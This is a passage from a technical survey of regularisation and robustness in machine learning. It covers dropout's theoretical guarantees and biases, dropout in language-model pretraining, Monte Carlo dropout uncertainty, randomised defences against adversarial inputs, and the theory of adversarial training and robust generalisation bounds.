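Noise on the network's inputs is harder to analyse because it passes through the hidden units' nonlinear activation functions before reaching the output. The loss may then not be convex in the multipliers, so a multiplier in the middle of its range could be worse than one at either end. Blanchet and colleagues could not find the worst-case noise distribution in general. They give only a heuristic argument for a Gaussian output model, with noise small enough to treat each hidden unit as linear. The theorem therefore does not establish the same protection for a deep network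 trained with dropout on its input pixels.

### Why perturbations chosen for each input escape the bound

The independence condition excludes many realistic perturbations. In the two-feature example, suppose a single fault either deletes both features or doubles both, with equal probability. Each multiplier still averages 1 and stays within its range. But with weights (1/3, 1/3), the expected squared error is (1 + 1/9)/2 = 5/9, which exceeds the theorem's bound of 1/3 for independent noise.

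An adversary can do much more by adapting the change to the input. In the earlier linear classifier with 1,000 weights of +0.1 or −0.1, suppose every feature is +0.5 or −0.5. If 510 features support the correct answer and 490 oppose it, the score in its favour is 1. Shrinking every supporting feature by 6% and enlarging every opposing one by 6% lowers the score to −2, which changes the answer.

The adversary's multipliers lie between 0.94 and 1.06 and average 0.999, so their size and average hardly differ from those of the noise the theorem permits. But they break the theorem's conditions because they depend on which features support the correct answer, so a low dropout loss gives no bound on robust error.

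Multiplicative noise also cannot change a feature whose value is zero. If black pixels have the value 0, the noise in the theorem leaves them black, but an adversary who may add up to 8/255 to any pixel value can brighten them.

### Choosing the dropout rate, and its cost

Adding data does not remove the shrinkage if the dropout rate stays fixed. In the two-feature example, the weights (1/3, 1/3) are best under dropout noise however many examples there are, so the model always predicts two thirds of the target. Blanchet and colleagues prove that, as the data grow, the weights of a generalised linear model trained with dropout approach those that are best for data with dropout noise, which usually differ from those that are best for the original data.

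Rescaling the predictions would not correct this in general, because some features lose more weight than others. In a linear regression with δ = 0.5, a feature unrelated to the rest receives half of its proper weight, while 100 identical copies of a feature together receive 99% of the proper weight for that feature. A model that uses both kinds of feature will therefore give the duplicated one too much weight relative to the other.

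Blanchet and colleagues avoid the bias in large samples by setting δ = c/√n, where n is the number of training examples. Their aim is to prevent the training loss from looking too good. Without dropout, the training loss of a large sample falls below the best weights' true loss on the population about half the time. The rule chooses c so that the training loss, measured under dropout noise, is at least that high with a chosen probability. The constant is

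c = z × σ/μ,

where z is 1.28 for a probability of 90% or 1.64 for 95%, σ is the standard deviation of the loss across examples, and μ measures how quickly dropout noise raises the expected loss. Both σ and μ depend on the true weights, which one has to estimate in practice.

The rule was tested on simulated linear regressions with ten predictors. The table shows how often the training loss was at least as high as the true loss.

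| Training examples | Target 80% | Target 90% | Target 95% | δ from cross-validation | No dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 77% | 88% | 94% | 52% | 40% |
| 10,000 | 79% | 90% | 94% | 49% | 47% |

The guarantee is asymptotic and assumes a fixed number of features, though the simulated results are close to their targets. Cross-validation chooses the rate that best predicts held-out data, so there is no reason to expect that rate to meet such a target.

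The rule also gives less protection against noise as the data set grows. In another simulation, σ/μ was about 1.4 and the 90% rule gave δ = 0.26 for 50 examples. With the same constant and 5,000 examples, δ would be 0.026. The theorem would then cover only noise that multiplies a feature by at most 1.03 and deletes it at most 2.6% of the time. Someone who expects a sensor to fail in 20% of cases needs a fixed rate of at least 0.2 for the theorem to cover those failures, and has to accept the bias.

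### Bounds on error for new examples

PAC-Bayes bounds ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct") limit a randomised predictor's error on new examples from the population. Such a predictor draws new weights for each prediction.

McAllester (2013), in *A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with A Dropout Bound*, derived one for dropout. Start with a list of weights Θ. For each prediction, set every weight to zero with probability δ, and otherwise add normally distributed noise with variance 1. Let L be the expected error of this predictor on new examples and L̂ its expected error on the n training examples. With probability at least 1 − η over the draw of the training set,

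L ≤ [1/(1 − 1/(2λ))] × [ L̂ + (λ/n) × ( (1 − δ)‖Θ‖₂²/2 + ln(1/η) ) ].

The training examples must be independent draws from the population, and one must fix δ and the constant λ > 1/2 before seeing them. The bound then holds for all Θ at once, including weights fitted to the training examples.

If there are 60,000 examples, with ‖Θ‖₂² = 4,000, L̂ = 5%, λ = 2 and η = 0.05, the bound on the error is 15.6% for δ = 0 and 11.1% for δ = 0.5. This assumes the training error L̂ is the same in both cases. A higher dropout rate reduces the term with ‖Θ‖₂² but usually increases L̂, so it does not always give a better bound.

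The bound applies to the randomised predictor on unperturbed inputs, whereas people normally deploy the full network without noise. It covers the average effect of random damage to the weights of the kind described, but not the effect of the worst damage.

Safder and Kim (2025), in *MAGDrop*, show how much such bounds can depend on where the noise is. They replaced deletions with normally distributed noise on the weights of a network's last layer, and used half of the CIFAR-10 training images to prepare the network and the other half to compute the bound. With noise on all of the last layer's weights, they could guarantee with 90% confidence only that the randomised network's error was at most 44.4%. Restricting the noise to 50 random directions lowered the bound to 18.8%, close to the measured error of about 17%. The bound does not cover the network without noise, which has a reported accuracy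 of 82.3%.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (Than and Phan, 2025) gives a bound that doesn't need a randomised predictor. The bound divides the input space into regions and uses the number of training examples in each. For a large image network with a validation error of about 20%, it guarantees an error of at most 30%. It requires only independent examples and a bounded loss, so it applies whether or not the network was trained with dropout. Again, the guarantee covers only unperturbed inputs.

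## Dropout in practice: large models, uncertainty estimates and attacked inputs

Dropout rates have fallen since Hinton and colleagues used 0.5 for hidden units. The language models BERT, GPT-2 and T5 used 0.1. Most models with more than 10 billion parameters, including GPT-3, PaLM and LLaMA, used no dropout, as Xue, Fu and colleagues (2023) noted in *To Repeat or Not To Repeat*.

### Language models that see each text once

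Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, tested whether leaving dropout out is justified. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and an epoch is one pass through the training data. They pretrained two kinds of model for a single epoch:

- BERT, which fills in masked words, with dropout rates of 0 and 0.1
- Pythia, which predicts the next token, in versions with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, with rates of 0 and 0.3

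They also tried "early dropout" on Pythia, which deletes units only during the first 35% of training.

All the models were tested on predicting held-out text. Pythia was also tested on BLiMP, which covers 67 grammatical phenomena with pairs of similar sentences, one grammatical and one not. An item counts as correct if the model assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to answer questions about a passage (SQuAD) and to judge whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI).

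The models without dropout did better on every measure, though only slightly on MNLI. Early dropout was also worse than none. In the larger Pythia, a dropout rate of 0.15 did less damage than 0.3. The models without dropout were easier to correct afterwards with one of two methods for editing stored facts. The direction of the effect is consistent, but 1.4 billion parameters is small for a language model, and larger models overfit more easily.

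Dropout is usually used to prevent overfitting, which is largely absent when a model trains for a single epoch. A network overfits when it trains on the same examples often enough to learn their accidental details. In a single epoch every example is new, so each training step moves, on average, in the direction that reduces the error on the whole population of texts. Dropout changes this objective to the error with units randomly deleted, which has the disadvantages of shrinking some weights and making each step noisier.

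Dropout can help even in a single epoch. In Mori and Mignacco's analysis, the student network used each example only once, and dropout helped when the labels were noisy. The case against dropout in language-model pretraining therefore rests on the experiments rather than on this argument.

### Repeated data and fine-tuning

Xue and colleagues trained T5 either on ample text or on about 134 million tokens repeated 256 times. The table shows how often it predicted masked tokens correctly.

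| Training data | No dropout | Dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Ample text | 64.5% | 63.6% |
| 134 million tokens, 256 epochs | 61.7% | 62.9% |

Dropout recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to repetition. A version with 2.8 billion parameters still overfitted slightly at a dropout rate of 0.1 and did best at 0.2 or 0.3. Starting dropout only after the first sixteenth of training worked about as well as using it throughout.

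Dropout also helped in later experiments that trained models for many epochs on the same data. Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model for 120 epochs on 3 billion tokens. Dropout at 0.1 in the feed-forward layers raised its average score on six benchmarks from 46.83 to 51.30, while a rate of 0.5 was too high. Dropout on the attention weights stopped the validation loss from rising but hardly improved the benchmark scores. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) also found that dropout helped a 1-billion-parameter model trained for 96 epochs, although that model still performed worse than one trained to fill in randomly masked text.

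*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) found a similar reversal for a different kind of noise, which randomly varies how words are split into tokens. This noise increased the loss after one or four epochs and reduced it after eight or sixteen.

Some of dropout's measured benefit may be due to weak baselines. Gao, Luo and colleagues' baseline used the usual weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights during training) of 0.1 and still overfit. Increasing it to 0.5, without dropout, raised the average score to 49.95, a gain about two thirds as large as dropout's. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, found that the best weight decay for repeated data was 30 times the usual value. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, cut the loss of a 257-million-parameter model from 3.88 to 3.42 through tuning that included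 much stronger weight decay. Randomly masking input tokens still helped after such tuning, but by much less. It lowered the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 3.347 to 3.317.

Fine-tuning usually makes several passes through a small data set, so overfitting is again a concern. Liu and colleagues kept dropout on when they fine-tuned BERT, at rates of 0.1 and 0.15, but did not test fine-tuning without it. *FedLoDrop* (2025) applied dropout to LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added weights trained while the original model stays fixed. Accuracy first rose with the dropout rate and then fell. The decline began at 0.3 on a standard collection of language tasks. The best rate varies between models. *Are Large Brainwave Foundation Models Capable Yet?* (2025) used 0.5 in the adapters of a small model of brain recordings, and accuracy stayed the same or improved.

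### Texts longer than those in training

A model can also overfit to the length of its training texts. In *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026) started with SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter language model pretrained on sequences of about 4,000 tokens (4K). They trained it on another billion tokens at the same length, then tested it on longer texts. The table shows its scores on RULER, a test of finding and using information in long inputs.

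| Further training | 4K | 8K | 32K |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dropout | 83.5 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Dropout 0.3, usual position | 76.1 | 22.5 | 0.9 |
| Dropout 0.3, directly before the linear layers | 74.1 | 50.6 | 25.5 |

The position of dropout matters because of normalisation, which divides a layer's signal by its overall size. Dropout keeps the signal's average the same but increases its overall size. If dropout comes before normalisation, as it usually does, the division therefore makes the average smaller during training than in later use. With a dropout rate of 0.3, and half of the signal's squared size coming from the part subject to dropout, the average is about 9% smaller in training. Applying dropout after normalisation avoids this mismatch.

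So dropout can help with one kind of distribution shift, even in a model that has not overfitted to particular texts. Here it also lowered performance by about nine points at the original length. Liu and colleagues did not test longer inputs, so their result does not conflict with this one.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Monte Carlo dropout keeps the deletions on after training and uses the variation they cause as a measure of uncertainty:

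1. Train a network with dropout.
2. Run the same input x through it T times, with new random deletions each time. Call the outputs f₁, …, f_T.
3. Use their average as the prediction and their standard deviation as its uncertainty.

This needs only one trained network, whereas a deep ensemble needs several and the bootstrap often needs hundreds.

Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani gave a Bayesian justification in 2016. Bayesian statistics starts with a prior distribution over possible weights and updates it with the data. The result, the posterior distribution, gives more probability to weights that explain the data well. Ideally, one would average the predictions of all possible networks, weighted by the posterior. Since nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a large network, variational inference looks within a family of simpler distributions for the q that minimises

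−(expected log-likelihood of the data under q) + (divergence of q from the prior).

Gal and Ghahramani used the family of distributions that dropout generates by randomly deleting units from a network with one set of weights. Each dropout training step then estimates the expected log-likelihood term of the variational objective, and weight decay approximates the term that penalizes divergence from the prior. On this view, a network trained with dropout contains an approximate posterior, and each test-time run with dropout draws one network from it.

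The best q in the family may still be far from the posterior. With a fixed dropout rate δ, every q deletes units with probability δ, no matter how much data there is.

A model with one feature shows the consequence. Suppose the feature always equals 1, and the target has an average of 2 and a variance of 1. Ordinary least squares estimates that average with a standard error of 1/√n, which is 0.1 for 100 examples and 0.01 for 10,000. With dropout, the best weight is 2(1 − δ), so every test-time run predicts either 0, if it deletes the feature, or 2. The standard deviation of these predictions is

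2√(δ(1 − δ)).

This is 0.6 for δ = 0.1 and 1.0 for δ = 0.5. It is the same for 100 examples as for a million, apart from small variations in the fitted weight. If the target's true average were 0, the spread would usually be smaller than the real standard error, because it is proportional to the fitted weight. In this example the spread measures how much the model relies on the feature, and gives little information about how well the data determine the weight.

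In a deep network the weights can change as data accumulate, so the spread may shrink, but nothing in the procedure guarantees it.

### Learned rates and comparisons with ensembles

Concrete dropout learns the dropout rate during training. Caldeira and Nord (2020), in *Deeply Uncertain*, tested it on a simulated pendulum, where a network estimates gravity from measurements of the pendulum's length and period. They compared it with an ensemble of ten networks and with a Bayesian neural network, which learns a distribution for each weight. All the networks trained on 90,000 examples with lengths between 0.2 and 0.8 metres. The table shows miscalibration, which measures how far the actual coverage of the prediction intervals is from the intended coverage, from 0 (perfect) to 0.5 (the worst possible).

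| Pendulum length | Concrete dropout | Ensemble | Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2–0.8 m (training range) | 0.019 | 0.026 | 0.035 |
| 0.8–1.2 m | 0.07 | 0.017 | 0.026 |
| 1.2–1.6 m | 0.21 | 0.035 | 0.067 |

The learned dropout rates fell below 0.0001. Such low rates were reasonable within the training range, where the networks had plenty of data, but they left almost no spread in the predictions outside it. When gravity itself was outside the training range, all three methods failed. Their predictions stayed near the top of the range, and their uncertainty estimates were far smaller than their errors.

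Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, fitted a small network with a fixed dropout rate of 0.15 to points on a curve, leaving out the middle of the range. A Bayesian neural network and a Gaussian process (a Bayesian model that works directly with possible curves) gave more uncertain predictions in the gap, but the spread of Monte Carlo dropout's predictions stayed roughly constant across the whole range. Combining networks trained with different random seeds also increased the uncertainty in the gap, and the result was closer to the Bayesian models when the networks had no dropout.

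A recent engineering test is more favourable to dropout. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* trained networks on 85 simulated impacts of a car's bumper beam and tested them on five others. With learned dropout rates, a band of two standard deviations on each side of the predicted displacement contained the true value at all 101 time steps of every test run. The ensemble of ten networks was more accurate but overconfident.

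Time steps from one crash are closely related, so the data are closer to five independent observations than to 505. The training objective also included a term that pushes the dropout rates towards 0.5, with a strength chosen by hand. The learned rates ended between about 0.08 and 0.14, and a different strength could have produced wider or narrower uncertainty intervals. The test shows that Monte Carlo dropout can give useful intervals on data similar to the training data, but it doesn't show that the method will identify unfamiliar inputs.

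### Random deletions as a defence against attacks

Slightly changing a network at random each time it is used looked like a promising defence, because an attacker cannot know exactly which version will receive the altered input. *Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness* (2018) tested two forms of this defence, one that added a little random noise to the trained weights and one that chose a network at random from a pool for each query. It reported that weight noise improved accuracy on attacked images by up to 74.2%. It also cited an earlier review of ten ways to detect adversarial inputs, in which only randomisation with dropout had looked promising.

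But the attacker in those experiments prepared each image against one fixed network, so they tested whether an attack transfers to a slightly different network. They did not test adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence and can account for its randomness.

Such an attacker can run the defended network many times, calculate for each run how the input should change, and average the results. Changes that help against only one random version tend to cancel out, leaving those that help against most versions. With enough runs, the attacker is in effect attacking the network's average behaviour, which is not random.

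The effect is easy to calculate for the earlier linear classifier, which has 1,000 weights of +0.1 or −0.1. Suppose every feature is +0.5 or −0.5, the score for the correct answer is 1, and the defence deletes each feature with probability 0.5 and doubles the rest. The attacker may change each feature by 0.03 but changes only those whose effect shows up in at least one trial run.

| Attack | Average score | Chance of a correct answer |
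|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 74% |
| Based on one run | −0.5 | 38% |
| Based on ten runs | −2.0 | 10% |

One run reveals only half of the features, so the attacker doesn't change the other half, but ten runs reveal all but about one in a thousand. A tester who used only the one-run attack would report 38% when the true figure is at most 10%. Even without an attack, the randomness lowers accuracy on this input, which the undefended classifier always gets right.

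Randomness also means that an attacker may succeed by resubmitting an input that failed before. If an altered input fails to fool the network 38% of the time, three submissions of it will all fail only about 5% of the time.

According to the same paper on randomness, newer attacks had defeated all but one of eight recent defences by 2018. The exception was a form of adversarial training. Some of the eight used randomness, including one that deleted units at test time.

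Randomness can still help against an attacker who averages over it. If the networks in a pool make different enough mistakes, there may be no small change to the input that fools most of them, so even the best attack will often fail. Adding noise to the input and taking a vote can also change the average behaviour enough to support a robustness certificate. Both protections come from how the whole collection of random versions behaves, so they remain even if the attacker knows exactly how the randomness works.

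## Adversarial training: the procedure and its theory

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Unlike dropout and bagging, adversarial training uses an attack to search for such inputs at every training step, then updates the weights to correct the mistakes it finds.

The attack can be very simple. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, with an error rate of 1.6%. They then shifted every pixel value by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, in whichever direction increased the model's loss. The error rate rose to 99%, although people can still read the altered digits.

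### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights w that minimise the average loss L(w; x, y) over the training examples. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as

minimise over w: the average over examples of [ max over allowed r of L(w; x + r, y) ].

The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is the training. If L counts mistakes, the objective is the robust error on the training set, and minimising it is robust empirical risk minimisation. A count has no useful gradient, so in practice L is usually the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural log of the probability the model gives the correct label.

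A misclassified input has a cross-entropy loss of at least ln 2, about 0.69, because the model assigns its correct label a probability of at most one half. If the largest loss in an example's perturbation set is below 0.69, no allowed change can cause the model to misclassify that example. This guarantee makes the objective attractive, but it requires the true maximum loss.

### One training step

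Mądry and colleagues used the following procedure for CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 255 and a limit of 8 on the change to each value:

1. Add a random offset between −8 and 8 to every pixel value.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.
3. Move every value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a value is now more than 8 from the original, bring it back to the limit.
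5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been seven moves.
6. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the altered image, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the loss.

Steps 2 to 5 are projected gradient ascent, usually called PGD (for "projected gradient descent"). If a pixel's offset starts at 3 and the loss keeps rising in the positive direction, the offset goes to 5, 7 and then 8, where it stays. Each weight update needs seven gradients for the attack and one for the weights, so training takes roughly eight times as much computation as usual.

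Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method is a one-step version that needs less computation. It moves every value by the full limit, in the direction given by the sign of the gradient at the original image. This is the best attack if the loss is linear over the whole perturbation set, but a network can learn to resist only this attack. A network that Mądry and colleagues trained on one-step attacks correctly classified 95.1% of images attacked in one step, 90.3% of unaltered images and 0% of images attacked in several steps. Its higher accuracy on one-step attacked images than on unaltered ones suggests that it had learned to infer the correct label from the pattern of the perturbation.

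Other variants trade clean loss against robust loss. Goodfellow and colleagues gave the two equal weight. TRADES, which More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, describe as making this trade-off explicit, minimises

L(w; x, y) + β × max over allowed r of D( f(x), f(x + r) ),

where D measures how much two lists of predicted probabilities differ. The clean loss rewards correct answers, and the other term rewards predictions that stay the same under attack. With β = 0 this is ordinary training. A very large β favours a model that gives every input the same answer, which is perfectly stable and useless.

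### Linear models, where the worst case has a formula

For a linear classifier, no search is necessary. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the margin m = y(w·x + b) be the score in favour of the correct answer. As in the first section, an adversary who may change each coordinate by ε can lower the margin by up to ε‖w‖₁. The logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−m)) therefore becomes

ln(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − m)).

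This is a convex function of the weights, so standard methods can find the weights that minimize it. The table uses the earlier classifier with 1,000 weights of ±0.1 and ε = 0.03, so ε‖w‖₁ = 3.

| Margin | Ordinary loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.313 | 2.127 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.313 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.0009 |

The formula resembles an L1 penalty, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss, except that the effect of ‖w‖₁ almost disappears once the margin is well above 3. An L1 penalty stays the same however confident the model is. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that an L1 penalty also overstates what an adversary can do to a deep network. On MNIST, adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25, while an L1 penalty on the first layer with a coefficient of only 0.0025 left the network with more than 5% error on the training data.

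Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, worked out the corresponding formula for squared error. With residual e = y − β·x, the worst-case loss is

(|e| + ε‖β‖)² = e² + 2ε|e|‖β‖ + ε²‖β‖².

The norm of β is ‖β‖₁ if the adversary may change each coordinate by up to ε, and ‖β‖₂ if the whole change may have Euclidean length up to ε. On data from 442 diabetes patients, training against per-coordinate changes gave almost the same coefficients as the lasso, which is least squares with an L1 penalty. Training against Euclidean changes gave results close to those of ridge regression, except that a large enough ε set every coefficient to zero.

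Unlike the lasso penalty, the middle term grows with the residual, so noisier data automatically get a stronger penalty. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that, for per-coordinate changes, one can choose a good ε without knowing the noise level, which the usual theory of the lasso requires.

When there are more parameters than examples, many weight vectors fit the data perfectly. Adversarial training then selects the perfect fit with the smallest norm for every ε up to some threshold, so raising ε within that range doesn't change the solution. Dropout behaves differently, as the earlier example with two features that both equal the target shows. For any ε below 1, (1, 0) and (1/2, 1/2) are equally good solutions when training against per-coordinate changes, since both have a worst-case squared error of ε². Dropout with δ = 0.5 gives (1/3, 1/3).

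The choice of norm also matters at test time. Ribeiro and colleagues' bound on the extra error grows with the square root of the number of features when the model has the smallest Euclidean norm among those that fit the training data perfectly and the adversary changes coordinates individually.

### Danskin's theorem

Adversarial training needs the gradient of the worst-case loss φ(w) = max over r of L(w; x + r, y), where the worst perturbation changes with the weights. Danskin's theorem, from the 1960s, gives conditions under which one can ignore this change. If L has a continuous gradient in w, the perturbation set is closed and bounded, and only one perturbation r* gives the maximum, then the gradient of φ is the gradient of L at r*, with r* held fixed. This is roughly because small movements away from a maximum barely affect the loss. Step 6 of the procedure can therefore treat the attacked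 image as an ordinary training example.

When several perturbations tie for the maximum, however, the rate at which φ changes in a given direction is the largest of the rates for the tied perturbations. Mądry and colleagues stated as a corollary that a step against the gradient at any one of them still lowers φ. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) showed in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* that such a step can fail to lower φ, however small it is.

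Cevher (2023), in *Mathematics of Data*, gives a counterexample. Let φ(w) be the maximum of w × r for r between −1 and 1, which is |w|. At w = 0, every r attains the maximum. Choosing r = 1 gives a gradient of 1, so gradient descent would lower w, but lowering w from 0 raises |w|.

Here w = 0 was already the best weight, but the same thing can happen when a better weight exists. Suppose two perturbations, A and B, have equal losses, and changing two weights by small amounts w₁ and w₂ changes the loss by 2w₁ + w₂ at A and by −w₁ + w₂ at B. A step of (−0.2, −0.1) against A's gradient lowers the loss at A by 0.5 but raises the loss at B by 0.1, so the worst-case loss goes up. Lowering only the second weight by 0.1 would have reduced both losses.

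Exact ties may be rare in deep networks, but near-ties seem to be common. Mądry and colleagues found many widely separated perturbations of the same image with similar, locally maximal losses. Even so, Cevher says the problem does not seem to matter in practice. Latorre and colleagues' method, which combines several attacks to find a better direction, improved robustness faster early in training. But standard adversarial training gave better results for networks with ReLU activations and batch normalisation, and Latorre and colleagues say current theory cannot explain this.

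Adversarial training can also fail because of how the model and the attacker take turns. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) proved that when a linear classifier and an adversary alternately choose their best response to each other, the process may never converge, even though the game has a unique equilibrium with a robust classifier. Directly minimising the formula for the worst-case loss avoids this problem, but deep networks have no such formula.

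### What the attack can miss

Danskin's theorem requires the true maximum. For a deep network, the loss usually has many local maxima within the perturbation set, and gradient ascent stops at whichever one it reaches. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that a suboptimal perturbation can give a useless or even zero update, which stalls training.

Mądry and colleagues tested how serious this is by starting the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that a network that resists this attack will resist any attack that uses only gradients. Their experiment is good evidence that restarting the same search would gain little. It can't rule out isolated perturbations with a much higher loss, and it provides little evidence about networks whose gradients are uninformative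 because of gradient masking.

The loss at the perturbation an attack finds is at most the worst-case loss. Adversarial training of a deep network therefore minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and a low value does not prove that the worst-case loss is low. The network that scored 95.1% against one-step attacks had a very low adversarial training loss. Bound-based training, covered in a later section, minimises an upper bound instead.

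The choice of loss creates a further gap. Cevher gives an example with four classes in which the correct answer is "dog" and the attacker can reach two altered images:

| Altered image | Dog | Cat | Frog | Clown | Cross-entropy loss | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | cat |
| B | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.35 | dog |

An attacker who maximises cross-entropy picks image B, which the model still classifies correctly, and misses the image that the model misclassifies. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) therefore gives the attacker a different goal from the model. For each wrong class, the attacker maximises that class's score minus the correct class's score, then keeps the result with the largest difference. An exact search will find a misclassified input if the perturbation set contains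 one. With ten classes, the attack takes nine searches per image, and for a deep network each search is only approximate.

### Bounds on robust error for new examples

Even an exact solution would only establish robustness on the training examples. The usual way to extend this guarantee to new examples is to prove uniform convergence, which means that, with high probability over the draw of the training set, every model in the class has a robust error on the training data close to its robust error on the population. This includes whichever model training selects.

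If each perturbation set has at most k members, one can treat n examples as at most kn labelled points. A class of VC dimension d can label these in at most about (kn)^d ways, and the number of examples needed depends on the logarithm of that count. According to a result that Montasser cites, robust empirical risk minimisation reaches a robust error of e with roughly d × log(k)/e examples, provided the class contains a perfectly robust model. The natural logarithm of k is 3.9 for the 49 small shifts of an image and about 8,700 for the 17^3,072 versions of a small colour image, so the bound on the number of examples is about 2,200 times as large in the second case.

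Smoothness can replace the limit on k. More and colleagues consider functions that are L-Lipschitz, meaning that the output changes by at most L per unit of distance. The largest value of such a function within a fixed distance of x is itself an L-Lipschitz function of x, and so is the smallest. The worst-case squared error is therefore the larger of two ordinary squared errors, both from functions in the same class. They use this to show that the worst-case losses have at most twice the Rademacher complexity of the clean losses. (Rademacher complexity measures how well a class can match random signs, and it limits the gap between training and population loss.)

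For this class, robust learning is not much harder than ordinary learning, but ordinary learning is already very hard because a class that contains every L-Lipschitz function is huge. With n training examples and p > 2 input coordinates, the standard bound shrinks like n^(−1/p), so halving it takes 2^p times as much data. For ten coordinates that is 1,024 times as much, and for images it is far more than anyone could collect.

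Other bounds use the structure of the network. Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *S2O*, set out one for ReLU networks with ℓ layers of h units, inputs of Euclidean length at most B, and perturbations of Euclidean length at most ε. With probability at least 1 − δ over n independent examples,

robust error ≤ robust margin error + C × √( [ (B + ε)² ℓ² h ln(ℓh) Φ + ln(ℓn/δ) ] / (γ²n) ).

The robust margin error is the share of training examples for which the worst perturbation leaves the correct class's score less than γ above the highest other score. Φ contains a product over all layers, in which each layer contributes the square of the largest factor by which it can stretch its input. C is an unspecified constant.

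The perturbation size hardly affects the square root. For small colour images B can be as large as 55, and at that size an ε of 0.5 raises (B + ε)² by less than 2%. The bound is weak even without an adversary. A network's margin cannot exceed √2 × B times the product of its layers' stretch factors, so the square root is always at least √(ℓ³h ln(ℓh)/(2n)). With ten layers of 100 units and 50,000 examples, this is 2.6. Unless C is below about 0.4, the bound on the error exceeds 100% whatever the weights are. Jin and colleagues extend the bound to account for correlations between weights, and use it mainly to motivate a new training penalty.

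Distributionally robust training gives a different kind of guarantee. Its adversary changes the whole training distribution instead of each example separately, within a limit on the average amount of movement. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also lets the adversary reweight the data, to account for the difference between a finite sample and the population. The parameter γ limits this reweighting. With γ = 0.1, for example, the adversary can shift about 10% of the probability to the worst possible inputs.

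They prove that, with high probability, the average worst-case loss on new data is at most the training loss against this adversary, if the training adversary may move the data slightly further than the test adversary. They call this a robustness certificate, although it bounds an average loss and proves nothing about any single prediction. The theorem needs independent examples from a bounded space and holds for all weights at once, but it requires

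γ > N × ln(4/s)/n,

where N is the number of balls of radius s needed to cover the space of possible examples, and s depends on the extra movement allowed in training. N grows exponentially with the dimension. Liu and colleagues argue that the condition is more practical than it looks because real images vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels, about 26 for CIFAR-10. But covering even a 26-dimensional ball of diameter 1 with balls of radius 0.1 takes at least 5²⁶ of them, or about 10¹⁸. With γ = 0.1, the theorem would then need more than 10¹⁹ training images, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000. Their method may still work well in practice, but at realistic sample sizes this theorem can't be the reason.

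### Robust learning can need more data

Better proofs might reduce these large data requirements, but they cannot eliminate them in every case. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that, for some data, every method needs extra examples.

In their model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and an example is y × θ plus independent normal noise in each of d coordinates. The vector θ is unknown and has a length of about √d. Suppose d = 10,000, every coordinate of θ is +1 or −1, the noise has a standard deviation of 5, and the adversary may change each coordinate by 0.25. A simple classifier multiplies each training example by its label and uses the average as its weights. The next table gives the classifier's approximate score in favour of the correct label.

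| Training examples | Average score | Standard deviation | Most the adversary can subtract | Clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 2,600 | 10,200 | below 0.01% | 53% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 950 | 3,800 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

With one training example, the weights are mostly noise. On a clean input the noise largely cancels, so the classifier is almost always right. But the adversary can exploit every noisy weight, because ‖w‖₁ adds up the weights' absolute values without cancellation. Averaging ten examples makes the weights much less noisy.

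Schmidt and colleagues proved that when the noise grows in proportion to d^(1/4), one example is enough for a clean error of 1%, while on the order of ε²√d examples are enough for a robust error of 1%. With fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples, every learning method has an expected robust error of almost 50%, about the same as always guessing one label. This limit applies to adversarial training, bagging, dropout and any network design. The proof uses only one perturbation per class, so the adversary doesn't need to know the classifier.

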